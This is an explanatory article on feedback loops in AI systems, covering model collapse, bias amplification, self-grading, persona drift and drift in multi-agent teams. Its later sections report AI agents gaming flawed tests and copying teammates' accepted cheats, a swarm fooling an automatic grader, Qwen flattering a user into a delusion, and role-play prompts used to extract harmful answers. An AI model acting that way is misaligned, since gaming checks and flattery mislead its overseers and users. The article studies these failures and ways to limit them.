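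Pipis and colleagues trace some of this looping to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to an earlier point 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five steps is correct will give each 14%. Going back is then the most likely single option, so at temperature 0 the model always goes back. They reproduced the effect by training small models to find their way through branching networks. At temperature 1 the loops mostly disappeared, but in one version of the task the models still took about 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner.

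When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, loops also became harder to leave as they went on, with the probability of going back climbing towards 1. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Bayes' rule suggests that so few examples can matter because the model's own choices become evidence about what kind of text it is writing. A normal example goes back 30% of the time at each decision, whereas a pure loop always does, so every return multiplies the odds of being in a pure loop by about 3.3. If those odds start at 1 to 999, they exceed 1 to 1 after six returns and reach about 170 to 1 after ten.

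Mistakes can build up in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their earlier errors are in the input, and that showing them only the most recent turns reduces the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 paper found the same problem in larger models, but not in models that reason before each answer.

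Any runaway feature eventually reaches a limit, because a probability can't exceed 1 and software caps the length of an answer. It then stops changing, so it can look exactly like a loop that has settled. You can tell them apart by whether the earlier changes shrank or grew. In the tint formula, each change is r times the one before. Changes of 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.0451 suggest that r = 0.95 and the loop will settle without reaching a limit. Changes of 0.05, 0.0515 and 0.053 suggest that r = 1.03 and the growth will stop only at a limit.

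### When the history keeps growing

A conversation is harder to analyse because its transcript keeps growing. The transcript can never return to an earlier state, so it has no fixed points or cycles, and only features of the recent messages can settle. The latest message alone also isn't enough to predict the next one, because two conversations whose latest message is "thank you" may continue differently.

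Keeping the whole history can by itself change the outcome. If the chance of heads in each round of coin flips is set to the share of heads in the last ten flips, the chain ends at all heads or all tails because it ignores earlier rounds. In a process called Pólya's urn, the whole history counts. For example, a conversation might begin with one message about music and one about food, and each new message takes its topic from a randomly chosen earlier one. The share of music settles in every run because each new message changes it less than the one before. But the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, since there is no bias and nothing attracts the conversation to a particular mix.

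Repeating a conversation from the same opening can reveal whether it behaves like the urn. When Ko and Geiping repeated debates, the debates returned to similar regions, which an urn-like process would rarely do. However, some may still have been moving when they were cut off.

In practice, software can't store an unlimited history. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested five speech models that listen and talk at the same time, and so add to their history even while silent. Three kept everything and ran out of room after 5 to 17.5 minutes. The other two, Moshi and PersonaPlex, dropped the oldest material once a four-minute window was full, so they could run indefinitely. The theorem about language models guarantees convergence once the window is full, but these two models converged on useless output. The researchers played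 them one side of recorded human conversations for up to an hour. In one run, PersonaPlex was repeating "you go back to your normal life" by the sixth minute, had gone silent by the ninth, and was talking gibberish by the thirteenth.

The gibberish started after about 2.7 window lengths in tests with windows of various sizes, even when the models' only input was silence. This suggests that discarding the history caused the gibberish, and keeping just the first stored entry prevented it in every test.

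Repetition had no such regular timing. When Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into the history, the models said it more often over the next 20 seconds, and the effect grew with the number of insertions. Keeping the first entry and penalising recently used words cut the share of conversations with sustained repetition from 65% to zero for Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% for PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex still fell into long silences in nearly half of its conversations.

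## What changes when the outputs are used to train the next model?

Clearing a speech model's history stops its gibberish, but it can't repair a successor trained on that gibberish. Retraining also adds estimation error, because a new model has to infer the whole range of outputs it should produce from limited examples, and its estimate is always slightly off. The next model learns from outputs that contain this error and adds its own.

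### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest case is a model with only two numbers, the centre and the variance of a bell curve. The variance is the average squared distance from the centre, so it measures spread. At each step, we draw 100 samples from the current curve and fit a new curve to them.

*Maximum likelihood*, the standard way to fit a curve, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. It puts the centre at the samples' average, which is slightly closer to them than the true centre is. With 100 samples, the fitted variance therefore averages 99% of the true value. If each generation is fitted to 100 samples from the previous one, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, to about 90% of the original after 10 generations and 37% after 100.

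Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still tends to zero. This happens because random gains and losses multiply. A variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value, although the two changes average to zero. After 100 generations with the correction, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left, while a few unusually wide curves keep the average over all runs at 100%. Without the correction, a typical run has only about 13% left. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing this kind of bias also slows the loss of variety in deep generative models.

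The centre also shifts, by about a tenth of the curve's standard deviation in each generation. These shifts shrink as the curve narrows, so the centre settles at a different place in each run. The corrected loop reaches an extreme even though no single step is biased, as do the coin-flip chains that repeat the last proportion.

Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes about 10,000 generations to fall by 1%. Rare items are lost much more easily. If a model only reproduces word frequencies, a word that appears once in its training text has a 37% chance of being absent from the next text of the same length, and an absent word never returns. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appears 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

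### From replacing data to keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse in a 2023 preprint, which *Nature* published the next year as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of that text, and the continuations became the training data for the next model. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. In a second series, each training set also included a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly.

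The later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. Estimation error doesn't fully explain these changes, because the models wrote with *beam search*, which follows several possible continuations at once and returns the most probable. This method favours likely text in every generation, as Griffiths and Kalish's maximising learners do. A penalty on repeated phrases made the results worse.

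In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a face generator, StyleGAN2, from scratch in each generation. When they trained each model only on the previous model's faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger every time, until it was far more visible than in the first model's pictures. This caricature exaggerated a feature that may have come from the generator's design. Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline, but they concluded that it only delayed it. Adding enough new photographs in every generation could prevent the decline.

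The bell curve shows why fresh data help. Suppose some of the 100 samples in each generation come from the original curve instead of the latest one. The expected variance then settles at about 99% of the original with 50 fresh samples, about 95% with 10, and about 66% with one. Alemohammad and colleagues found in similar simulations that the final error doesn't depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of synthetic data could improve the result, because it carried information from real samples that earlier models had seen.

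Fresh data may not be necessary. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, considered loops that reuse the same real data in every round. They proved that such a loop stays near the best model of its type if the first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. In the simplest case, take λ synthetic samples for every real one, and so many of both that random error disappears. The centre of the new bell curve is then a weighted average of the true centre and the previous one, so each round multiplies the distance from the true centre by

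λ/(1 + λ).

Each round of retraining halves the error when the data is half real and half synthetic, and cuts it by 10% when there are nine synthetic samples for every real one. In an experiment with pictures of faces, retraining on half real and half synthetic pictures gave about the same quality as retraining on real pictures alone.

The two groups reached different conclusions about fixed real data partly because they mixed it with synthetic data differently. Alemohammad and colleagues kept adding synthetic faces to the pool, so the share of real data fell with every generation, and they trained each model from scratch. Bertrand and colleagues held the share constant and continued training the previous model.

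Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned a different assumption, that each generation's data replace the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model learned only from the previous model's stories, its error on the original kind of story rose. When they added each model's stories to the original collection and all earlier outputs, the error stayed level or fell. To check whether the larger training set explained this, they also trained models on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

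The error has an exact formula for models that fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In the table, the first model's error is set to 1.

| What each new model learns from | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest outputs | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The latest outputs, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all outputs so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

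In the last row, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data when it is added, so its random error shifts the fit by a tenth as much. Test error depends on the square of the shift, so the batches contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Much of the difference between these results and Shumailov and colleagues' therefore comes from whether the original data stay in the training set. Vats and colleagues' photograph models also had no original pictures after the start, and their outputs were close to noise by the tenth generation. But keeping all the data didn't fully protect Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models, which they trained on celebrity photographs. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

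### What counts as collapse

Researchers can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In the experiment with StyleGAN2, the distance between real and generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this a failure because the pictures had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as support for their view because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, some count any increase, and others concern lost variety, missing rare cases or invented content.

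Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Shumailov and colleagues' results also fit several definitions. In the Shumailov team's bell-curve theorem, the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the centre wanders, not because the variance shrinks. In the 2023 version of their language-model experiment, by contrast, perplexity on real text rose, fell back, and levelled off 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

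*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of real data. By this test, keeping all the data doesn't prevent collapse in the straight-line example. The error after 100 generations is 1.63, but 100 times as much real data would have reduced it to about 0.01. A developer who only wants to keep the model from getting worse can accept an error of 1.63, but the extra data hasn't improved the model.

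According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Suppose someone estimates average height from records in which one entry in a thousand is 10 centimetres too high. Collecting more records of the same quality reduces the random error, but the estimate will settle 0.01 centimetres too high. It then stops improving, though the remaining error may be too small to matter.

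Recent theory qualifies the reassuring results. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and describes small fixed shares as insufficient. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that even when every generation receives fresh real data, the error from cutting the diffusion process short is enough on its own to move the models gradually away from the real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

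There is much less evidence about the mixtures that companies actually use. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that deleting all earlier data is unrealistic, since Meta trained its first three generations of Llama on 1.4, 2 and then 15 trillion tokens. That growth makes full replacement unlikely, but the totals don't show how much of the text came from models or how it affected the results. Alemohammad and colleagues found generated pictures in LAION-5B, a web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. None of these studies compares a leading commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without the synthetic part of its data.

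Two of the position paper's four authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper isn't a neutral verdict on the dispute either. Schaeffer and colleagues do accept that the loss of rare cases is a serious threat. A model's average error can hide this loss, because rare cases contribute little to it.

### Does retraining amplify social bias?

Before the debate about collapse, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) asked in *Data Feedback Loops* what happens to a particular bias when a model's outputs are added to its training data. They imagined an online service where some people tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's tags. The developer regularly collects all the tags and retrains the model on them.

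Suppose that training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data, and that each round brings m human tags and k model tags. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total added bias can never exceed

δ·(m + k)/m.

This is the limit b/(1 − r) from the yellow tint example, where b is now δ, the amount added in each round, and r is the model's share of new tags. The bias can reach at most twice δ if the model supplies half the new tags, and at most five times δ if it supplies 80%.

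The size of δ depends largely on whether the model samples or always gives its best guess. Suppose two thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. A model that always gives its best guess will label everyone a nurse. Taori and Hashimoto call training *consistently calibrated* if the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data, and they found that feedback loops with this kind of training stay stable.

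The first experiment used small pictures, half of them of dogs. The classifier gave one best guess per picture, but its mistakes roughly reproduced the proportions in the training data. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

The result was very different for a model that labelled what people in photographs were doing and whether they were male or female. Across activities such as cooking, about 70% of the people in the original data were female, but the first model already labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models made 80% of the labels and 95% when they made half. Training the first model therefore caused most of the increase, and feedback added the rest. With δ at 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit, because even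 doubling δ would take the share past 100%. Activities with mostly male participants became more male at the same time.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on completing sentences. They used the number of quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with a form of random sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Training the beam-search model five times as long made it behave more like a sampler and lowered the final average to 0.8. It also made the model much worse at predicting unseen text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599.

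In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the photographs in image datasets with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the original captions. They then trained one model to match pictures with text and two others to write captions.

Bias grew on some measures but not others. As the share of generated data rose, the matching model's performance gap between age groups widened, its gap between men and women narrowed, and its gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the tests on this model showed no clear trend. Skin-tone bias increased in one captioning model but not in the other.

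Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photographs were already unbalanced, so generated pictures with similar biases changed little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have kept the new models from learning about age or sex. If so, training on pictures from sharper generators could make the new models more biased.

The study covered only one round of replacement and training, so it can't show whether any of these biases would compound, but it does show that generated data needn't increase every bias. Keeping some real pictures also prevented most of the drop in caption quality. On one standard measure, the better captioning model scored 105.0 with real photographs, 102.4 with 80% generated pictures and 84.6 with generated pictures alone.

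### What selecting and checking outputs does

The loops described so far mostly train on whatever the model produces, but people often keep only the outputs they like. Training on this selection pushes the next model towards whatever they selected for. If people choose sharp, conventional portraits, the next model will make more of them, and unusual portraits will become rarer.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested this by setting their generators to favour quality over variety. The pictures stayed realistic for longer, but their variety fell faster than without the setting. In the bell-curve example, if selection removes 10% of the variance in every generation, about 32% remains after ten generations of selection and estimation error together, compared with 90% under estimation error alone. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* also cites evidence that biased selection can speed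 up collapse.

Keeping only the outputs that pass a correctness check is also selection, but it can improve the model. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker passes every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. About 94% of the answers that pass are correct. If the next model trains on those answers and gets 94% of the problems right, and the checker works equally well, about 99% of the answers that pass in the next round will be correct.

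In general, checking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

(pass rate of correct answers)/(pass rate of wrong answers),

which is 10 here. A checker that passes both at the same rate adds nothing, and one that prefers confident mistakes makes the next model worse. The improvement comes from information the model's raw outputs didn't supply, such as the result of running a program or the judgement of someone who knows the answer. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that earlier studies prevented degradation by adding a verifier or fresh real data. It also introduces a training method that it says can prevent degradation without new outside information, though the original real data stay in every training set.

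Keeping only correct answers can narrow what the next model learns, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps only the correct answers, 90% of the next training set will be easy problems. Having the model try the hard problems more often can restore the balance, but problems it never solves will still contribute no examples.

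## Does a goal, a person or an outside check stop the drift?

Outside information can improve a retraining loop, and it can also steady a loop in which the model stays the same. An *anchor* is anything from outside a loop that pulls it back, such as the original input, new data, a test or a person.

### The arithmetic of an anchor

In the yellow tint example, x is the tint a picture has gained over the original, and each pass turns x into r·x + b. Suppose that after every pass, the user blends the new copy with the original, which makes up a share a of the mixture. The original has no added tint, so

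x(n+1) = (1 − a)·(r·x(n) + b).

Blending in a fraction a of the original multiplies both r and b by 1 − a. The loop settles if (1 − a)·r is below 1, and its limit is then (1 − a)·b/(1 − (1 − a)·r). The table uses b = 0.05, as before, and a = 10%.

| r | Long run without an anchor | Long run with a 10% anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.45 |
| 1.03 | no limit | 0.62 |

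People first notice the tint at 1, so none of these tints becomes visible with the anchor. But an anchor can be too weak. With r = 1.03, mixing back 2% of the original doesn't stop the tint from growing without limit, and mixing back 3% still lets it reach 54.

Blending also undoes changes the user wants. If r is 1 and each pass is supposed to brighten the picture by 1 unit, a 10% anchor keeps the total gain below 9 units. An anchor can also pull towards the wrong place. If the reference picture has a tint of t, the loop with r = 1 settles at 0.45 + t, so it takes on the reference's whole error. Similarly, in Ko and Geiping's debates, a different partner drew a model away from its usual ending, but partly towards the partner's usual ending.

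### Models that grade their own work

People often have a chatbot criticise its own answer and then revise it. The instruction sets a goal, but the model judges whether a revision has met it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. One task was to translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. In each of ten rounds, a model listed the errors in its latest translation and wrote a new one. The new translation replaced the old one only if the model gave it a better score.

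Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. A human rater scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first round and after the last. On average, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations, although software rated them as increasingly fluent.

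In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes. It wrote instead that four rats without diabetes had developed the disease, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this at −11. Two revisions later, "rats without diabetes" had become "non-diabetic rats", and GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

Some of this overrating comes from selection. Even a grader with no preference for its own work will overrate whatever it picks if it makes random errors. If it picks the translation it scores highest from 32 equally good ones, it will overrate that translation by about two standard deviations of its error. When LLaMA 2 7B chose among 32 of its own translations, it overrated its choice by 20.9 points, compared with 8.75 for a single translation. Xu and colleagues also had models reword translations from another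 system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals but overrated the reworded versions. That suggests a preference for their own style, but rewording also made the translations worse, so the models may have missed the new errors.

With outside feedback, by contrast, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily over five rounds. A program called InstructScore compared each translation with a correct one and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. So these models could fix errors that they couldn't find on their own. InstructScore needs a correct translation for comparison, which limits its use, because someone who already has one has little need for the model's.

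Starting afresh is another way to keep a model's errors out of its next attempt. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, gradually fell as it refined its own solutions. Accuracy rose steadily when the model instead solved each problem several times independently and the most common answer was chosen. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by errors in their input, so other models may lose less accuracy when refining their solutions. Choosing the most common answer also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays.

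#### New data and a time to stop

New data in every round may not be enough to stop the drift. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 advised rice farmers using records from 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan, then revised its advice ten times. In each round, it wrote code to analyze the records further and used the results in the next version. Twelve crop scientists, who didn't know the order of the versions, scored each one from 1 to 7 on seven criteria.

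The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three revisions, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early revisions made the advice more specific. The first version recommended "shallow flooding" in hot periods, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later revisions kept adding material, including more and more discussion of costs, although the records contained no prices. By the end, the model had produced 93 figures. The scientists rated only one chain of revisions, so the best stopping point may differ in others.

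Fourteen AI judges rated the advice highest after four revisions, close to the scientists' choice, but scored every criterion too high. They also rated the last version above the first, while the scientists rated it well below. An AI judge could therefore help decide when to stop, but not if the rule is to continue as long as the advice is better than the first version.

*GIER* (2025), which introduces another method of self-revision, reports a similar pattern. On a task of finding evidence for scientific claims, the share of relevant evidence found rose by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7% in the first three rounds, then rose by 0.1% and fell by 0.9% in the next two. Stopping early takes no extra computation, but someone has to find the best round to stop at for each kind of task.

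#### When passing the check makes things worse

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the most a self-improvement loop can achieve depends on how well its checking signal replaces human judgement. An imperfect check can also let a loop fall below its starting point. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update can raise a program's score on a benchmark with a time limit while lowering its true ability. For example, a program might solve 20 tasks but score 0 because it solves them all too slowly. Each update makes one of the slow solutions fast enough and breaks another. After ten updates, the program scores 10 but can solve only 10 tasks. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but they would take more computing time.

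### When "better" has no end point

A test can show whether code still works, so code seems easier to keep from drifting than advice, but an instruction to improve it sets no stopping point. The data scientist Max Woolf asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program and then repeatedly told it to "write better code". Given a million random numbers, the program had to find the difference between the largest and smallest whose digits add up to 30. The Decoder's *Repeated "write better code" prompts can make AI-generated code 100x faster* reports that the code became 100 times faster than the first attempt. It also gained features typical of large companies' software, which Woolf hadn't asked for and the task didn't need.

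The code ran faster, which was an improvement by a measure outside the model. The extra features suggest that the model also treated "better" as more elaborate. Testing the answer wouldn't restrain that growth, because code with unnecessary parts can still return the right number. Limiting the code's length would, but it could also remove something useful.

Another developer had a coding agent try about 200 times to improve the quality of one codebase. In a Hacker News discussion of the experiment (2025), one commenter said that 200 people given the same exercise would produce 200 different results, because programmers don't agree on what a high-quality codebase is. If so, "improve the quality" is a weak anchor even before the loop starts, because the agent has to supply its own standard. A goal such as "make this function return within a second" would give the agent a standard it could meet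 and a reason to stop.

### People in the loop

A person who reads each output could correct the drift, but might also drift with the loop. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), using a task with a right answer. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

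The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. Another 50 people then did the task with this AI. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs 33% of the time. Their initial answers also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" before they worked with the AI to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Glickman and Sharot report an effect size of d = 0.84, meaning that the average shift was 0.84 standard deviations.

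The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Trained on accurate labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. Trained on random labels with the same 3-point lean, it chose "more sad" every time, just as a model that can't tell nurses from doctors labels everyone a nurse.

Replacing the AI with people stopped the growth. A group trained on the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group had. When another group saw those answers, its own share of "more sad" answers hardly moved, from 50.6% to 51.5%. People shifted less when they believed the AI's answers came from a person, and even a person's answers shifted them when they believed those came from an AI.

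One pass through this loop roughly doubled the bias, from 3 points in the first group to 6 in the last. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a new AI on the last group's answers, so it isn't known whether the bias would keep growing. If it doubled with every pass, three more would bring it close to the maximum of 50 points. People working alone tended to correct themselves. The first group chose "more sad" 57% of the time in its first block and 52% afterwards. A person may therefore limit the drift better by judging without seeing the AI's answer, although that takes more time.

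The same influence can improve judgement. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points (d = 0.32). Working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the gain in accuracy was 3.6 points and the bias was 5.0 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were poor judges of when they needed protection.

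Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, had a similar effect. White men made up 85% of the financial managers it drew. After briefly viewing these pictures, people picked the white man from six faces as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

### Conversations that reinforce a belief

In a long conversation, the person and the chatbot can each take the other's last message as support. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They found that leading models are sycophantic, and that this can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. It also increased people's trust in the model and their preference for it. A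 user who picks the chatbot that agrees most adds to the drift instead of limiting it. These results show that flattery affects people, but they don't show that a belief grows over a long series of conversations.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how such a conversation can escalate. A simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept rejecting its doubts. By the time the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen was saying that the user was "touching the edges of something real", and it later called the user a pioneer. A real person might have stopped or changed the subject, so the example shows that Qwen can respond this way but not how often it does.

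#### Measuring the drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues traced this change to the character the model was playing. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the models' internal activity in each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average of these roles to the model's default character, the helpful assistant. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to that default. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B far from the assistant end, both wrote mystical, poetic prose similar to Claude's bliss conversations, but the researchers didn't test Claude.

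Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another AI as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the latest message affects the model's position more than its previous position does.

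In one conversation, Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it returned to its usual range after the user asked several ordinary questions about how to research investments. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. An ordinary task is an easy way to bring the model back, but it works only if the user wants to talk about something else.

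*Activation capping* acts on the model directly by setting a minimum, τ, for the reply's position along the axis. It raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With τ = 10, a position of 7 becomes 10, while a position of 12 stays at 12. Unlike blending with the original, capping has no effect until the model drifts too far. Lu and colleagues set τ so that a quarter of their recorded replies fell below it, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

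Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role-play to obtain them. Scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and following instructions, did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result on new prompts might be somewhat worse. Without capping, this kind of prompt had worked 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so many attempts would still succeed.

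The evidence that capping stops gradual drift comes from a few conversations. With the cap on, Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theories about AI consciousness and no longer encouraged the delusion. But the researchers replayed the user's original messages, so they couldn't see how the user would have responded to the calmer replies. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

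### Cheating that spreads through a team

When AI agents share their work, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws, spreads this way. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete.

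Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, since some problems may have been easier to cheat on. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid kept the instructions the same and added one accepted cheat to the record. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44 to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude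 Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The automated test was meant to keep agents accurate, but it led them towards the wrong answer. Rejecting a cheat afterwards helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An "accepted" label seems to act as permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. But even when a cheat is rejected, the next agent can see code that passes the test.

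Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate test, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was already accepted in the record. The warning also had to be in the chat. A note in the record from an honest agent, saying it had stopped work on the task, made almost no difference.

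Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating grew from 11 to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a single cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

Clearing the history helped too. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents without that earlier exposure. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. However, the fresh agent loses any useful experience the notes leave out.

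An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why agents that warn of a problem may also need the power to stop it. According to the technology site tbreak, a swarm of AI agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the swarm had got the remaining 34 problems past the grader. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

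Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Agents can't see these tests, so they can't easily write code to fit them. Someone would still have to make sure that the tests are correct. The system could also delete rejected cheats from the shared record so that later agents never see the method, but Vaid leaves that for future research.
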